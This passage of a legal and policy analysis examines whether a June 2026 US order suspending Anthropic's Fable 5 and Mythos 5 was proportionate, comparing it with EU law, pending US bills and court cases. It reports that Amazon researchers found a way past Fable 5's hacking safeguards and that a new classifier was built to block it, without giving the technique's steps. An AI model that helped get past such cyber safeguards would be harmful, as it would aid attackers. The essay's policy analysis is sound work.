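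| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority may restrict a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | When the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons | The exact grounds | The factual basis and main reasons for a final order, a preliminary basis for a provisional one |
| Chance to respond | Normally at least 10 working days beforehand | Notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent, then a fast hearing on request |
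| Review | EU courts | Federal courts in Washington, D.C. |
| Expiry | No fixed date | 45 or 90 days |

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an American bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would require the secretary to justify the order at the hearing. The bill also accounts for marginal risk, because it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". An order can apply to certain users or uses instead of the whole model, and the secretary must describe any correction that would remove the danger. But the secretary could issue the order even if such a correction were available, and so could suspend a model that a narrower measure would make safe enough.

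Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. They don't discuss whether either new bill would make officials look for a narrower measure first.

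General US administrative law would fill part of that gap unless Congress exempted the new regulator. An agency must normally give at least brief grounds for denying an application, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. Neither rule requires the agency to choose the least restrictive option. Under a licensing system, delay is also a restriction, because a model stays off the market until officials approve it.

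Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already works. In October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework for approving models, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

The EU Act and the FRONTIER Act give developers the right to a hearing. A virologist who loses access to a model would have no such right, and could rarely challenge the Commission's decision directly, because EU courts require challengers to show that a decision affects them individually. A developer that wants good relations with its regulator may accept an order that its users would have challenged.

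## The US order of June 2026, taken through the whole test

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic's public release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

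### What happened between 9 June and 1 July

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and had told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

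The two sides describe the following day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national in any country used either model, with no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

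Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. In practice, Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

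On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of approved customers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked it to do so.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new safety classifier. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for weaknesses in its own models, work with officials on later releases and report misuse.

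### Security or punishment

Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, and the government's account is consistent with it. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave that account on X the day after the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks also said the government wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that he denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

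That dispute is the main reason to suspect that the June order was a punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before.

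Anthropic sued and won one of its cases on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge compared what officials said with what they did. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" days after threatening to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to do either of these things.

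Another court, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the government in a related case. A divided panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling concerns the June order.

A judge who applied the same method to the June order would find weaker evidence of punishment. The complaint came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to hurt it. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, one reason was that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 more organisations than officials had approved, including a South Korean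 telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The government also lifted the order once it had a fix, which it would have had less reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic.

Some facts point the other way. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason why the government had singled out one company. However, an official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set.

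The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials did worry about other companies' models. But it came after widespread criticism of the June order, so it is weak evidence of what they were thinking on 12 June. The request also caused less disruption than the order, because nobody had yet started to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether OpenAI was free to refuse. One person told Axios that the order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House.

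The order probably passes the first step. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but someone had reported a real flaw, and several agencies and companies had raised concerns. Under the American rule on mixed motives, the government could still win by showing that it would have treated a company it liked the same way. A judge who doubted that would have good reason to examine the remaining steps more strictly.

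### Whether the order removed any danger

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models. If these results are right, the marginal risk of the reported behaviour was close to zero. On the severity scale Anthropic proposed afterwards, a bypass that adds no capability scores 0.

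Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents and that the researchers had asked the model for the kind of help defenders need every day.

On 14 June, 54 security professionals sent an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The signatories included Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), they accepted that Anthropic's new models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but said that other models, including Chinese ones, had equivalent abilities. They wrote that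 it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced, and asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks. Many signatories work for companies that use or sell such tools, so they had something to lose from the order, but they also know what attackers can already do.

The government has a better reply than its critics usually allow, because officials could say that the few vulnerabilities in the report were only a sample and that they were worried about what else the flaw might expose. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If one team got past the safeguards within days of the launch, another might get further. Anthropic answers that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities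 that set Mythos apart.

Officials and Anthropic could have settled this disagreement by trying the technique on the hard tasks that only Mythos can do. Until someone did, the order was suitable, because taking the model offline removed whatever danger the flaw posed.

It is harder to see how the part of the order covering Mythos 5 helped. Anthropic had given that model only to a small number of trusted organisations, with fewer safeguards from the start, so they did not need a bypass. A flaw in Fable 5's classifier was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Concern about the South Korean company would be a reason, but Anthropic had already cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request, according to a source close to Anthropic. A Canadian court would also reject that concern if officials raised it only after the order.

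The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute had already made progress towards a much broader jailbreak before the launch, so it was one of the organisations most likely to find the next flaw.

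### Narrower measures on 12 June

The government says it tried something milder first, and senior officials called the export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. If Anthropic's account of the call is right, it had 90 minutes, which is too little time to train and test a new classifier, so the choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model amounted to a demand to withdraw it. If the official's account is right, Anthropic had most of a day, which was still too little for a fix but enough to pause access voluntarily.

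The table compares the order with five narrower measures.

| Measure | Protection compared with the order | Who loses access | Available on 12 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline of several days for a fix, with Fable 5 online | Less until the fix is ready | Nobody | Yes |
| Passing all programming requests to Opus 4.8 until then | Probably a little less | Programmers lose the stronger model | Perhaps within days |
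| The new classifier | Almost as much against the reported technique | Some programmers with harmless requests | No |
| A block on named countries | Less, because people evade it and Americans can misuse models too | People in those countries | Yes, and Anthropic already had one |
| The same order with exemptions for Anthropic's staff and approved partners | Almost the same | The general public | Yes |

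The two sides eventually chose the new classifier as the alternative. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that, in the few others, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The classifier would plainly have been less restrictive than taking the model offline, but it did not exist when Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic built it in the two weeks after the order. Under the reasoning that applies to any unfinished safeguard, the shutdown could be necessary only until the classifier was ready.

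When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Officials accepted this, so they can hardly have thought that finding those vulnerabilities was the danger. The arrangement makes sense only if they feared what Fable 5 might do with harder requests.

It also shows that officials settled for less than perfect protection. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, they had at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those. If the aim is zero risk, no narrower measure can match a shutdown. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts was enough on 30 June, though it would not have met the original demand.

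Until the classifier was ready, Anthropic could probably have used a cruder one that recognised programming in general and sent all of it to the weaker model, much as its June biology classifier did with biology. That would have been a serious loss for programmers, who are among Fable 5's main users, but lawyers, translators and students could have kept using it. A determined attacker might still have disguised a programming task as something else, so this measure fails Barak's strict requirement of equal protection but could well satisfy Bilchitz's more moderate one.

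The order could have been limited to named countries, since one of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found it odd that the order nevertheless covered every foreign national. A Canadian programmer has no more connection with Russian military intelligence than an American one. But a narrower order would have added very little if it only repeated Anthropic's existing block on the countries it considered adversarial, which scientists there had used resellers to get around.

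Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. As written, the order would have left Fable 5 available to any American criminal, and it protected against them only because Anthropic could not carry it out that way.

The order most clearly fails on the last row of the table. Several weeks earlier, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad. It could have exempted those organisations on 12 June without exempting the 50 it had not approved. It could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, who had to work on the repair. The second letter exempted those employees and a set of partners two weeks later, and the government has not explained what had changed. Even under the strict reading of necessity, the order did not have to cover these groups.

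Whether the shutdown was defensible for the general public depends on how long it lasted. A day or two, while experts from both sides tried the technique on harder tasks, would be defensible if the government had reason to fear a worst-case outcome. Eighteen days is much harder to defend, because Anthropic's results on other models were available early and officials could have repeated those tests in an afternoon.

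### Eighteen days offline against an attack that might have happened

By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but most lost little because they had used it for three days at most and all of Anthropic's other models stayed online. Professional biologists lost almost nothing, since Fable 5 had already been sending their questions to a weaker model.

The heaviest losses fell on a few users. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, relies on Canadian developers who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That claim is easy to doubt, because Legion's competitors lost the same model on the same evening. Legion's complaint would have been stronger if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because then only companies with foreign staff would have fallen behind.

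Defenders lost the use of both models, and Anthropic lost income. Customers learned that a product they had built on could suddenly become unavailable, a harm that continued after the model returned.

The harm averted is much harder to estimate. Suppose ten million people a day would have used Fable 5 and each lost 50 cents a day by using something else. Over 18 days that comes to $90 million. If the flaw could have led to an attack costing $10 billion, the order breaks even at a 0.9% chance of such an attack during those 18 days. The chance was far smaller if Anthropic is right about the flaw, but 0.9% might be a reasonable guess if the flaw gave access to everything Mythos can do.

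But comparing the order with doing nothing makes it look better than it should. Suppose that sending only programming requests to Opus 4.8 would have removed 90% of the danger for a fifth of the burden, or $18 million. The full shutdown would then have cost another $72 million to remove the remaining 10%. That would have been worthwhile only if the chance of an attack within less than three weeks was at least 7.2%, or about one in 14. Even someone quite worried about the flaw might doubt that the chance was that high.

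Alexy's formula gives a similar answer and shows how the case changed over time. A judge could rate the loss of Fable 5 as moderate (2), a major cyberattack as serious (4), and the abstract weights as equal. On 12 June the government had a report from a credible company with great expertise, so its claim was at least plausible (1/2). The result is 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie, so the government may act. Once tests showed that other models could do the same things, the claim that the flaw was grave dropped to "not evidently false" (1/4). The result then rises to 2, and the order fails the test.

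### Legal authority and the Legion lawsuit

An American court would first have asked whether Congress had given the Commerce Department the power to issue the order. Export law lets the department control the transfer of technology to foreigners, even inside the United States, but users of Fable 5 never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown points out that the department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

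Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". If Bullock is right, the order would fail the requirement of a basis in law, which comes before proportionality.

Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that it went beyond the export control statute and other laws. Anthropic did not join the case. The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the suit, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). American courts can sometimes decide a dispute after the measure has ended, if it was too short for a full hearing and is likely to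 happen again. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* might have qualified, but the court couldn't rule on it once Legion had dropped the suit.

### How an American judge might have ruled

If the statute did allow the order, the government would have had a good chance of defending it. Many of the users cut off were foreign citizens outside the United States, who have no rights under the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. American users could invoke their right to receive information. The government would reply that the order did not mention them and that they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A judge who accepted this would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and defer to officials on how serious the flaw was, as in the *TikTok* case.

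Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary rules of administrative law, so a challenger could not simply argue that the order was arbitrary.

The Pentagon case shows that an American court can enforce a necessity test when Congress has written one into a statute. The supply chain law required Hegseth to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". His letter repeated those words, but the judge found nothing in the record about which measures he had considered. The provisions that Lutnick cited, which refer to technology essential to national security and to unacceptable risks of diversion, give a judge much less to enforce.

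Under American law, the order was probably vulnerable on legal authority but fairly safe on proportionality, at least for its first days. Proof of retaliation would change that, because courts' deference to the government on security doesn't extend to punishing a critic.

### *Bank Mellat* and the verdict elsewhere

British judges faced a similar measure in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had barred everyone in Britain's financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because it believed the bank had helped finance Iran's nuclear programme. The bank had provided services to companies involved in the programme, but said it had not done so knowingly.

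The UK Supreme Court accepted that stopping nuclear proliferation was important enough to justify severe measures and that the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgement, but a majority still struck down the measure against Bank Mellat. Lord Sumption reasoned that the danger came from international banking itself, because any Iranian bank could unknowingly serve the weapons programme. The Treasury had left other Iranian banks free to operate in London and could not explain why Bank Mellat was different, so singling it out was arbitrary and disproportionate. The majority also held that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its side first.

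The dissenters, led by Lord Reed, thought the court should have left the choice to ministers. They reasoned that removing one bank that had already served the programme would at least hinder the people running it, even if other banks could take its place.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the resemblance to the Treasury case is close, because many models could find simple vulnerabilities but the government acted against one company. A British court would ask what set that company apart, as it asked the Treasury. American officials had a better answer than the Treasury ever did, which was that only Mythos-class models passed their bar. But that answer works only if the flaw gave access to what makes Mythos special, and a court would want evidence that it did.

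The order would probably have failed on procedure. Anthropic got ninety minutes and no details, barely more than the bank got, and it could have used a proper hearing to show officials its results. Government agencies had known about the launch in advance and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected, which would weaken any argument that the order was urgent.

EU judges would reach much the same result if an EU authority had issued the order. A demonstrated flaw is more than the hypothetical risk that *Pfizer* ruled out as a basis for action, so an authority could have suspended Fable 5 for a short time. But it would have had to disclose at least the essence of its grounds and treat similar risks consistently. A letter without detailed reasons, aimed at one developer, would probably fail on those two points before the judges had to assess the flaw themselves.

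The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the strictest of these standards. It protects information "regardless of frontiers" and covers foreigners living in America. The order barred a Canadian developer and a British safety tester from an entire model because of one technique for bypassing one classifier. That ban was far from the least intrusive measure.
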